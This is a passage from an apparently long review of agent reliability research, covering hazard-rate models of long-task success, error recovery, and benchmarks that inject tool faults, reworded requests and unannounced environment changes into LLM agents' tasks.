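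Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on recordings of the expert. It then acts by itself, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The researchers add these labelled situations to the dataset, retrain the learner on all of it and repeat the process, so the learner also trains on situations that its own mistakes led to.

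The bound on the extra cost becomes

extra cost ≤ uTε (plus a constant)

Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. The new term, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over right after it. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to T.

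This guarantee holds only if someone can supply the expert's answer for any situation the learner reaches, the learner can achieve a low error rate on the combined data, and the number of training rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. Mistakes must also be repairable, because otherwise u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. In the shop, an expert could easily recover from a search under the wrong email address, but not from returning the wrong item when the policy allows one return per order.

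A learner may also be unable to copy the expert exactly, for example because a robot's body differs from a person's. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that such a learner must make some mistakes, and can only find out which ones are serious by interacting with the environment.

Like DAgger, reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent on its own attempts, but it provides a reward instead of the expert's answer, so the DAgger bound does not apply. Whether RL makes language-model agents more robust than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does has to be tested experimentally.

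### A half-life for agents

For real tasks, it is often unclear what counts as a step. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, avoided the problem by measuring a task's length as the time a person needs for it. They work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalysed their results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, given that it hasn't failed already. Success then declines like a radioactive isotope:

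S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's length and h the half-life, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's.

The half-life also determines the horizon for every other success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data in early 2025, had a half-life of 59 minutes. By the formula, its 80% horizon is 19 minutes and its 99% horizon is 51 seconds. METR estimated the 80% horizon at 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough to 19 given the noise.

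Other models fit less well. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons that were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard implies a factor of 3.1. Agents failed on short tasks more often than the theory allowed. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after seeing another researcher's fit of a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

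S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Estimates of k were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent would complete 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. But its 99% horizon would be about 1/1,200 of its 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 under a constant hazard. Ord adds that METR's own curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer than the Weibull curve does. These data therefore can't establish how long a task an agent can handle with 99% reliability.

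### Mixed difficulty looks like a falling hazard

Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy, with a chance of success at each step of p = 0.99, and half are hard, with p = 0.90. The average success rate is 63% at 10 steps. If the hazard were constant, the rate at 20 steps would be the square of that, 39%, but it is actually 47%. The agent's chance of error never changes within a task, but it seems to become more reliable over time because the runs that survive the first 10 steps are mostly on easy tasks.

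Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that if a curve of the kind METR uses has a 50% horizon at least four times its 80% horizon, it could come entirely from tasks that each have a constant hazard. It could even come from tasks in which the hazard rises. METR's 50% horizons are 4 to 6 times its 80% horizons, so the evidence that changed Ord's mind does not show that the hazard falls within a task.

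Repeated runs of the same tasks provide more information, because the gap between single-try success and pass^2 shows how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao used this gap to separate differences between tasks from changes in the hazard during a task. He did not find a falling hazard in any of his main analyses of METR's data. Using pairs of runs made at different times, he found signs of a rising hazard in the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, and in three of the five he could test in the newer one.

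That reading also assumes that the first half of a long task is as hard as a task of half the length. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which a 24-step task was identical to the first 24 steps of a 48-step one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b, at 48 and 96 steps, the difference was 32 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Neither model was working as an agent, so the effect may be a different size in agents, but the experiments undermine both the apparent rise in METR's data and the pⁿ model. If longer tasks are harder from the first step, p depends on n, and final results alone can't distinguish this from a hazard that rises during the task.

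### Errors that cluster

Errors may also depend on each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this can make the chance of an error-free run much higher or lower than pⁿ. For example, an agent could average 95% accuracy per step by failing at every step in one run out of twenty and making no errors in the rest. It would complete 95% of 30-step tasks, while the formula predicts 21%.

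Sinha and colleagues found one source of dependence between steps, a model's own earlier errors, in a deliberately simple task. In each turn the model looked up a number in a list and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without reasoning first, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. To find out why, they replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this happened in larger models too. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Leading models now usually reason before they act, so this effect is probably weaker in current agents than in the 2025 models they tested.

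An effect that begins only after the first mistake cannot change the chance of an error-free run. It increases the damage after a mistake and makes recovery less likely, as in Ross and Bagnell's argument. It can also make an estimate of p too low if the estimate uses all the steps of a run, because the steps after a mistake lower the average.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the formula pⁿ directly by running nine older or smaller models on synthetic tasks of varying length. The formula, which assumes the same chance of success at every step, described the results better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, meaning that an error becomes more likely as a run continues. But these averages appear to include steps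 taken after the first error. If so, they would fall even if the chance of a first error stayed constant, which may explain why pⁿ usually fit best.

### What recovery changes

The assumption that any mistake ruins the task is the least realistic for an agent that reads the results of its actions. Suppose that it notices and repairs a share c of its errors before they do lasting harm. If its error rate per step is q, and repairs take no additional steps, the chance of success is

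S(n) = (1 − q(1 − c))ⁿ

For a 30-step task this gives:

| Errors per step | None repaired | 20% repaired | 80% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 62% | 89% |
| 5% | 21% | 29% | 74% |

Raising the error rate from 2% to 5%, as in the first example, lowers the success rate by 33 percentage points if the agent repairs none of its errors. If it repairs 80% of them, the drop is 15 points and the robustness ratio is 0.83 instead of 0.39.

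A change can also make an agent worse at recovering from its errors. If a tool that used to report an error now returns an empty result, the agent may make no more mistakes than before but notice fewer of them. With the error rate still at 2%, a fall in the share of errors repaired from 80% to 20% lowers success from 89% to 62%. This 27-point drop is nearly twice the drop caused by the higher error rate. A test that measures only how often an agent makes mistakes would not detect the cause.

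The formula is still pⁿ, where p is the chance that a step leaves no unrepaired error. Ord took the good fit of a constant hazard as indirect evidence that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. But an agent that repairs most of its errors would produce the same kind of curve with a longer half-life, so the curve's shape alone is weak evidence about recovery. People succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the figures mix people of different ability.

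Repairs take time in practice, and an unrepaired error can get worse while the agent keeps working. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run as clean, contaminated (with an unrepaired error) or failed. At each step, a contaminated run has a chance r of being repaired and a chance b of failing for good. If r is 0.20 and b is 0.05, the agent eventually repairs 80% of its errors, since 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8. Long-run survival in this model depends mainly on r.

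Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, generalise the idea. They sort the steps of recorded runs into states, such as planning or reading a tool result, then count how often each state leads to another, to success or to failure. From these counts they calculate the chance of success within any number of steps. They can also estimate the effect of a local change, such as adding a fallback tool, without rerunning the benchmark. The method assumes that the current state is enough to predict the next one, and includes a test of this assumption, which correlated errors could violate. On seven controlled sets of runs, its predictions were within about 5 percentage points of held-out results. They have not yet validated it on raw runs from τ-bench or SWE-bench.

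Agents repair many of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that they usually recognised an error about one step after making it, and that the median recovery took two steps. Models differed more in how often they recovered than in how quickly. Some recoveries took up to 48 steps on web tasks and 78 on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. An agent limited to 50 steps would have run out before completing the 78-step recovery.

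An agent that recognises a mistake may still be unable to undo it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the agent's history and its environment together, so the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with what it learned. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks, but it works because the researchers control the whole environment. A shop could restore its order database in the same way, but it couldn't take back an email that a customer had already read.

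## Experiments that disturb tools, data and instructions

Researchers can measure the effect of a changed environment most directly by rerunning an agent on the same tasks with one condition changed. Such experiments have found losses of reliability ranging from none to almost total, sometimes for the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed no loss on airline tasks when Rabanser and colleagues made some of its tool calls fail. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a fault into every task, and the same model's success rate fell from 70% to an average of 31%. The two tests differ in how often a fault reached the agent, how easily the agent could notice it, and what it could do next.

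### Faults, new formats and reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and code. The protocol calls for five runs of each task.

In the fault test, a fifth of tool calls failed before automatic retries. Nine in ten of these faults were plain error messages reporting timeouts, server errors, rate limits or refused connections. Only 7% were incomplete or empty results. The format test renamed fields and reformatted dates, and it also altered the GAIA questions, for example by putting them in lower case and adding "please" and "thank you".

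Most agents stayed close to their baseline under faults and new formats, but their results varied more with reworded instructions. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Robustness on GAIA* page, six of the eight highest-ranked agents kept at least 97% of their baseline success under faults, and all eight kept at least 93% with new formats. With reworded instructions, none kept more than 94%, and one kept only 70%.

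Three Holistic Agent Leaderboard pages give the robustness ratios of individual models: *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model (release) | Baseline success | Ratio under faults | Ratio with new formats | Ratio with reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 42.3% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
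| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Small differences in this table could easily be due to chance. The GPT-5.5 figures, for example, are consistent with 62 successes in 78 runs before the format change and 57 in 78 after it, a difference of five runs. That total would mean three runs per task instead of five. Claude 3.5 Haiku had larger losses, about 8 percentage points under faults and 11 under rewording.

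Rewording hurt several models more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leads to one of a few sequences of tool calls however the customer words it. But an agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start a different web search and build every later step on the wrong pages.

They also find it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but do worse when instructions are reworded. These results can't show that wording is a greater danger than tool failure, because the rewording test was much more severe. Every run in that test had a reworded instruction, and the simulated airline customer kept the same style throughout the conversation. In the fault test, because of the retries, an error probably reached the agent on only about 2% of its calls, and an incomplete or empty result on about one call in 700.

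The rewording test may have changed the difficulty of the questions as well as their wording. GPT-4o wrote the new versions under instructions to preserve all the information, but the described clean-up removed only formatting debris and very short texts. One GAIA-style question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A sample rewording names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. If other rewordings lost information, some of the measured fall came from worse questions.

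Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used one scaffold per benchmark and did not test database migrations or new versions of a tool. The near-perfect ratios therefore apply to mild disturbances.

### A small test with short tasks

In ReliabilityBench, Gupta also found fairly small falls in reliability. He tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two runs per setting. Each model used two scaffolds, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its own failures.

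Rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1% and GPT-4o's from 95.0% to 88.8%. Faults lowered Gemini's success rate by 7.5 points with ReAct and by 10 points with Reflexion. Gupta suggests that Reflexion's self-review may amplify a fault's effect, but a gap of 2.5 points on 20 tasks is too small to establish this.

Gupta also ranks the faults and names rate limits, in which a service rejects a call because it has received too many, as the most harmful. This may be true, but his data are weak evidence for it. Agents passed 98.75% of runs when every fault was a timeout, 97.5% when every fault was an incomplete response, and 93.75% when every fault was a rate limit. Each percentage comes from 80 runs, so timeouts and rate limits differ by four runs.

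The tasks were also easy. In one, the agent books a meeting at a given time in an empty calendar, and scheduling tasks took an average of 2.1 tool calls. In a short task, a fault has few chances to occur, and there are few later steps for it to affect.

### Two harsher tests

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger falls in *AgentNoiseBench*. They disturbed a quarter of the tasks in τ²-bench and in VitaBench, which also tests agents that talk with users, as well as 500 questions that require several searches. They ran each task four times. User noise consisted of vague or contradictory instructions, irrelevant details, changes of topic and requests that probed the agent's limits. Tool noise consisted of failed calls, missing data, wrong facts, misleading text and clutter.

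Wang and colleagues' results cover 25 configurations, with some models counted twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average success on τ²-bench was 64% without noise, 56% with user noise and 42% with tool noise. On VitaBench it was 41% without noise, 33% with user noise and 32% with tool noise, so the source of the noise hardly mattered there. They report an overall drop of 20.8%, which matches their table only if the drop is relative to the success rate without noise, not in percentage points.

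Wang and colleagues took the categories of noise from logs of real conversations, but they repeatedly adjusted the instructions of the model that wrote the noise, to make it as damaging as possible to a reference agent without making the task impossible. The noise therefore doesn't represent what agents meet in ordinary use, and the test falls somewhere between an ordinary fault and an attack. They give OpenAI's o3 as an example of a reference agent, yet o3 kept a larger share of its success rate under tool noise on τ²-bench than any other model, falling from 70% to 57%.

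For most models, noise in the middle of a run did more harm than noise near the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents are still cautious early on and have few choices left near the end, but in the middle they act confidently on what they have read.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks in which tools malfunction but the right answer can still be reached. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0% and the much older GPT-4o solved 35.9%.

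Those scores have no baseline, so Tian and colleagues measured the fall by running five models on 200 of the tasks with both faulty and clean tools. Success rates were about 35 to 50 percentage points lower with the faulty tools. Reviewers and automatic checks had confirmed that the tasks remained solvable, so the drop came from agents missing a way to recover.

Each task has one of five hazards:

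| Hazard | What happens | Average success of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right value comes back in an unexpected form, such as with units added | 58% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its description | 42% |
| Execution failure | The tool times out or crashes | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several sources are incomplete or disagree | 32% |
| Invocation error | Something between the agent and the tool drops or alters the agent's arguments | 26% |

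Tian and colleagues assigned each hazard only to tasks that suited it, so part of the difference between rows may come from the tasks. A fair comparison would test all five hazards on the same tasks.

### How often a disturbance reaches the agent

A rough formula shows how much the severity of a test matters. Among tasks that an agent would otherwise complete, let f be the share of runs in which a disturbance reaches it, and r the share of those runs in which it recovers and finishes. The robustness ratio is then

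R = 1 − f(1 − r)

An agent that recovers from 80% of faults would look almost unaffected in one test and lose a fifth of its successes in another. That recovery rate is realistic for plain error messages, since Gupta's ReAct agents recovered from 38 of the 47 they received. In the fault test by Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that makes ten calls would receive an error in about 19% of runs, so its ratio would be 0.96. In ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, every task contains a fault, so the ratio would be 0.80.

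Gupta's test lies between the two. About 17.5% of calls failed, and the software around the tools did not retry them. A task with four calls would contain at least one fault about 54% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.89. That is not far from the 7.5-point loss he measured with ReAct.

The formula uses the same r for every disturbance, but r depends heavily on the type of fault. It can be above 0.8 for a timeout and close to zero for a wrong number that looks plausible.

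### Visible errors and silent wrong data

Suppose that a customer of the online shop wants to exchange a grey kettle for a blue one. The service that holds stock levels is down for half a minute, and during that time the agent's stock check returns

`{"item": "kettle-blue", "stock": null}`

Nothing marks the null as a failure, so the agent takes it to mean that there are no blue kettles. It tells the customer so and offers a refund, which she accepts. The agent records a return, which uses up the one return or exchange the shop allows per order. A minute later, the same stock check would have shown 14 blue kettles.

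Now suppose that the tool had returned this instead:

`503 error: stock service unavailable, try again`

This response contains no value to misread. The agent calls the tool again, finds 14 kettles and makes the exchange. The model, customer and outage are the same in both versions, and only the tool's response differs. A careful agent might notice that null is not the same as zero and check again in the first version too, but nothing in the result prompts it to.

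ToolMaze tests this contrast on a large scale. It has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, and Zhu and colleagues ran nine models on each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault. A fault is either visible, such as an error code, or silent, such as a negative stock count in an otherwise normal response. It is either temporary, so that a second call works, or permanent. Every model receives the same faulty response in the same task. The researchers then repeated the runs with faults after adding to the prompt a warning that tools might fail and advice on how to recover.

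| Model | Warning in prompt | No fault | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | – | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | – | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |
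| Qwen3.5-397B | No | 42.0% | 42.3% | 18.8% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | – | 48.8% | 24.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |

Silent faults sharply reduced success. When given no warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 64% of its baseline success if a temporary fault was visible, and 7% if it was silent. These falls are much too large to be chance. The full results list two sets of scores for the undisturbed tasks, apparently from two runs with the same prompt, and no model's two scores differ by more than 3.5 points.

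Zhu and colleagues also measured how often agents responded correctly to the faults they met, whether or not they finished the task. With the warning, the nine models recovered on average from 81% of visible temporary faults but only about 28% of silent ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% for visible faults and about 18% for silent ones. The average gap between visible and silent faults was 37 percentage points.

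Some silent errors may be impossible to detect. A negative stock count is obviously wrong, but a price that is off by a few euros could look normal. Still, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on silent temporary faults from 7% to 43%, so in at least a third of the tasks the model could cope with the fault but did not do so unprompted. It is unclear whether the faults in the other tasks were detectable.

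An agent warned to distrust its tools might also repeat calls that had worked or reject correct results. Zhu and colleagues did not measure this. They used the warning only in runs that contained a fault, so they can't say how often it would happen in ordinary work.

Two of the other studies seem to contradict ToolMaze. Wang and colleagues found that failed calls, which are usually easy to notice, were the most harmful kind of tool noise, with an average score of 0.31. Missing data and clutter did less harm. Agents in ToolBench-X also did worse with crashed tools than with values in an unexpected form.

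The likely reason is that these comparisons vary both whether the agent can notice the problem and whether it still has the information it needs. A cluttered or strangely formatted response still contains the right value, while a failed call returns nothing. ToolMaze comes closer to separating the two factors because, for both visible and silent temporary faults, the first response is useless and a second call gives the right one. The evidence for an advantage of visible errors is therefore strongest where the correct value is equally easy to obtain whether the error is visible or silent.

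### What the agent can do next

Even a visible error is hard to handle if retrying doesn't work. In ToolMaze, making a visible fault permanent lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 49% to 27% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. An agent then has to find another tool or, if there is none, recognise that the task is impossible and stop. Zhu and colleagues count stopping as a success in that case.

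Agents did best when a single tool in the task had substitutes. They did worse on tasks with no alternative, even though stopping counted as correct there. They also did worse when the alternatives formed several interlocking routes, but those tasks were longer.

Limits on steps, tool calls and retries can prevent an agent from recovering from a fault it could otherwise overcome. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) sets such limits in 6,800 tasks with faults that other researchers can replay exactly. Methods that checked a tool's expected arguments recovered better from certain faults, but overall success remained limited, partly because some faults were severe.

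Agents often miss an available workaround because they misjudge what went wrong. Tian and colleagues examined what agents did right after their first failed call. Depending on the model, agents called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases and gave up at once in fewer than 12%. Neither response predicted success well. Retrying is right after a timeout, but it is useless if one of the tool's arguments has been renamed. In nearly half of the failed runs, agents kept making calls without recovering.

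A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. When an agent had failed one of the 200 tasks, Tian and colleagues gave it either ten more rounds or a brief hint saying what was wrong with the tools. Extra rounds raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while hints raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini's success rate reached 52% with extra rounds and 84% with hints.

The hint closed most of the gap to performance with clean tools, so these models could usually recover once they were told what the problem was. But the hint depended on the researchers knowing which runs had failed and why, information that no deployed agent has. The result is therefore better read as an estimate of how much good error messages could help than as a fix that a company could deploy.

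Diagnosing a failure is also not enough if the agent lacks the basic ability to do the task. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which simulates tool failures on τ²-bench, found that training agents to recover did not remove this lack of ability in telecom tasks.

### Strong and weak models

Stronger models often keep a larger share of their performance, but there are many exceptions. On GAIA, two agents with baseline success rates of 22% and 30% kept 84% and 70% of their success when GPT-4o reworded the questions, while the six with baselines above 37% kept 87% to 94%. In percentage points, however, the agent that kept 70% lost about 9, close to the loss of about 8 for an agent with a 71.5% baseline that kept 89%.

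In ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest baseline score, but visible temporary faults lowered it by 28 points. The same faults lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by less than 2 points, from 69.8% to 68.0%. When the prompt included the warning, Claude reached 75.5% and overtook DeepSeek. Claude could evidently recover from these faults but often didn't under the standard prompt. A ranking of models by robustness can therefore depend on a few sentences in the prompt.

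Zhu and colleagues also compared six open models of different sizes. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. They conclude that greater size alone does not make models robust. Six models from different developers are weak evidence for a trend, and recovery from silent faults is so low that differences between models are hard to detect. The finding is consistent with the overall pattern in ToolMaze, where even the best models nearly always missed silent faults unless they had a warning.

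Evidence conflicts on whether step-by-step reasoning makes agents more robust. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are mostly less robust, because they build elaborate explanations around the noise instead of discarding it. Yet in their own table, reasoning models kept a smaller share of their success on average only in the search questions, and a larger share on τ²-bench and VitaBench. The clearest cases are models they tested both with and without reasoning. Under tool noise on τ²-bench, GLM-4.6 scored 48% without reasoning and 56% with it, although its baseline barely differed (74% and 75%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 48% and 57%, with baselines of 71% and 73%. In ToolBench-X, switching on reasoning raised one Qwen model's score from 37.2% to 41.9%.

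The newest models in these experiments date from spring 2026, so the figures may understate what the strongest current agents can do. The differences between tests are likely to last longer than any single score. An agent that recovers from nearly all timeouts could still accept a plausible wrong value, because it only has to retry after a timeout but must doubt a normal-looking result to catch the error.

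### From a measured fall to an expected loss

These experiments keep the tasks the same and deliberately change the conditions, so if reliability falls by more than chance would explain, that is good evidence that the change caused it. The cause is harder to identify when observing agents at work, where a fall might be due to a new tool, harder requests or an update to the model.

These experiments can't show how often a shop would encounter such changes, because their designers choose the frequency. Rabanser and colleagues set it at a fifth of calls, Zhu and colleagues put a fault into every task, and Tian and colleagues chose hazards to suit their tasks.

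The unmeasured frequency of a fault can matter more than the measured recovery rate. Suppose that a shop's agent recovers from 81% of visible temporary faults and 28% of silent ones, the averages in ToolMaze with a warning. If 10% of returns meet a visible fault and 0.1% meet a silent one, visible faults cause 1.9% of otherwise successful returns to fail, and silent faults cause 0.07% to fail. Silent faults do less damage in this shop only because they are rarer. If both kinds were equally common, silent faults would cause nearly four times as many failures as visible ones.

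Real faults also tend to occur together, whereas experiments usually introduce them separately in each call or task. An hour-long payment outage, for example, affects every refund in that hour. The same average loss of 2% could mean that two refunds in every hundred fail throughout the year, or that nearly all of them fail for a week.

Gupta nonetheless offers the rule of thumb that an agent scoring 90% on a benchmark should be expected to achieve 70–80% in production. His experiment can't support this, because he did not measure how often tools fail in production or how customers word their requests there. A company could easily find timeouts and rate limits in its own logs, but a null that an agent misread as zero stock would look like any other successful call.

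## Experiments in which conditions change during the work

An agent can fail because something it learned earlier is no longer true. Suppose the online shop's agent can book return pick-ups through three couriers, and finds in the morning that only courier A's booking tool works. At noon that tool stops working and courier B's starts. The agent has to notice that its bookings now fail and try another courier. It could also have prepared for trouble by booking the urgent pick-ups early.

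A success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent fails to notice changes or notices them but fails to revise its plan correctly. An agent that notices 90% of changes and revises correctly after half of those copes with 45% of all changes, and so does one that notices half and revises correctly after 90% of those. An agent will almost always notice a change that is announced, so comparing its success rates on announced and unannounced versions of the same change can show which ability is lacking.

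### Unannounced switches between tools

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) presents a test much like the courier example. It adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which psychologists change the rule for sorting cards without telling the person sorting them.

The agent handles 90 requests to arrange meetings, using three groups of five calendar tools. All fifteen tools take the same arguments and do the same job, but only one group works at a time, and tools in the other groups return a bare failure message. Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three separate branches. B keeps working in the first, A works again in the second, and C works for the first time in the third. After request 65, each branch splits again in the same way.

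Branching isolates the effect of a switch. Separate runs may differ by request 40, since one may have settled on group B while another still mixes A and B. A long history may itself affect the agent. Branches share a history up to the point where they split and have the same length, so any difference from the branch where B keeps working comes from the switch or from chance.

The table shows the share of requests 41 to 65 that agents completed, with 16 runs per model. To complete a request, an agent had to call at least one working calendar tool and the necessary supporting tools, and avoid forbidden actions such as sending an email.

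| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time | Drop from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 11 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 28 points |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 40 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 41 points |

GPT-5.5's reliability fell the least, but it may not have detected the switch. It often called tools from several groups for the same request, so one of them was likely to work. After the switch to C, only a quarter of its calendar calls went to group C. Calling several groups protects against changes the agent hasn't detected, but it requires extra calls. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in six runs and completed 99% of requests after the switch to C. The weaker models more often kept using one combination of groups that left out the working one.

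GPT-5.5 lost its lead in the branch where A had worked again and a switch to C followed. The switch lowered its completion rate to 69%, compared with 100% when A kept working. MiMo-V2.5's rate fell from 100% to 68% after the same switch.

### Noticing a failure without changing the plan

Ye's records suggest that revision is often the harder part. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro never switched away from tool group A, which had stopped working after request 15. At request 41 it tried two of A's tools, wrote "All failed", and took an afternoon time from a time-zone tool. It then drafted an invitation for 1:30 p.m., although the user had asked for a morning meeting.

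Ye also replaced the bare failure message with one that said the tool was temporarily unavailable. This barely changed how well GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched to the working group, though they had only five and four such runs, respectively. The result is compatible with ToolMaze, where agents did much better when errors were visible, because the bare message in Ye's test already showed that a call had failed. The only thing the agents didn't know was that another group had begun to work, and they could have discovered this by trying it.

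A different prompt helped some models much more. It told the agent to keep using the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups as soon as it failed. Ye measures the effect with set-shifting accuracy,

Φ = s_1 × s_2 × … × s_K

where s_k is the share of calendar calls that go to the working group after switch k. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo-V2.5 went only from 0.13 to 0.15, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 0.25 to 0.32. The two stronger models could therefore follow a good policy that they did not adopt unprompted. But Φ also penalises hedging. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.28 in the branch where B kept working and it completed 98% of requests, so part of its gain may reflect fewer unnecessary calls rather than more completed work.

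The policy also suits an artificial setting in which one group always works and the others never do. If a courier's tool failed at random one time in ten, an agent that left it after every failure would often switch unnecessarily. Ye suggests testing random failures next.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, found a similar weakness in agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents often encountered evidence that their environment had changed but failed to diagnose the cause and revise their strategy. To create each change, the researchers' system takes a successful run, identifies an assumption it relied on, such as where a resource is located, and makes that assumption false. It then checks that the task is still solvable.

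When a failure produces no error message, an agent's main difficulty is noticing it. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) let agents keep their files and history across up to 40 tasks. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and reused it in later tasks. If a task needed the 131st contact, the script would return an incomplete list that looked normal. Over 1,574 runs by three models, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit and 86.7% with scripts that checked for missing records. The researchers did not assign the scripts at random, so harder tasks may explain part of the difference.

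Agents can also revise too much. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) makes part of an agent's stored knowledge wrong between tasks and tests whether the agent corrects only that part. *STT-Arena* (2026) includes changes that make the task impossible, and the right revision is then to report this.

### Many changes at once

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, combined several kinds of change in a grid game. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door within a fixed number of steps, such as 200. It sees only the five-by-five area around it, and some squares may be shown incorrectly. Hazards spread, and every 25 steps the conditions governing movement and energy use can change. Every 50 steps the game may move the agent to another square, and at step 100 the agent's actions become less reliable or use more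 resources.

Five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes.

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

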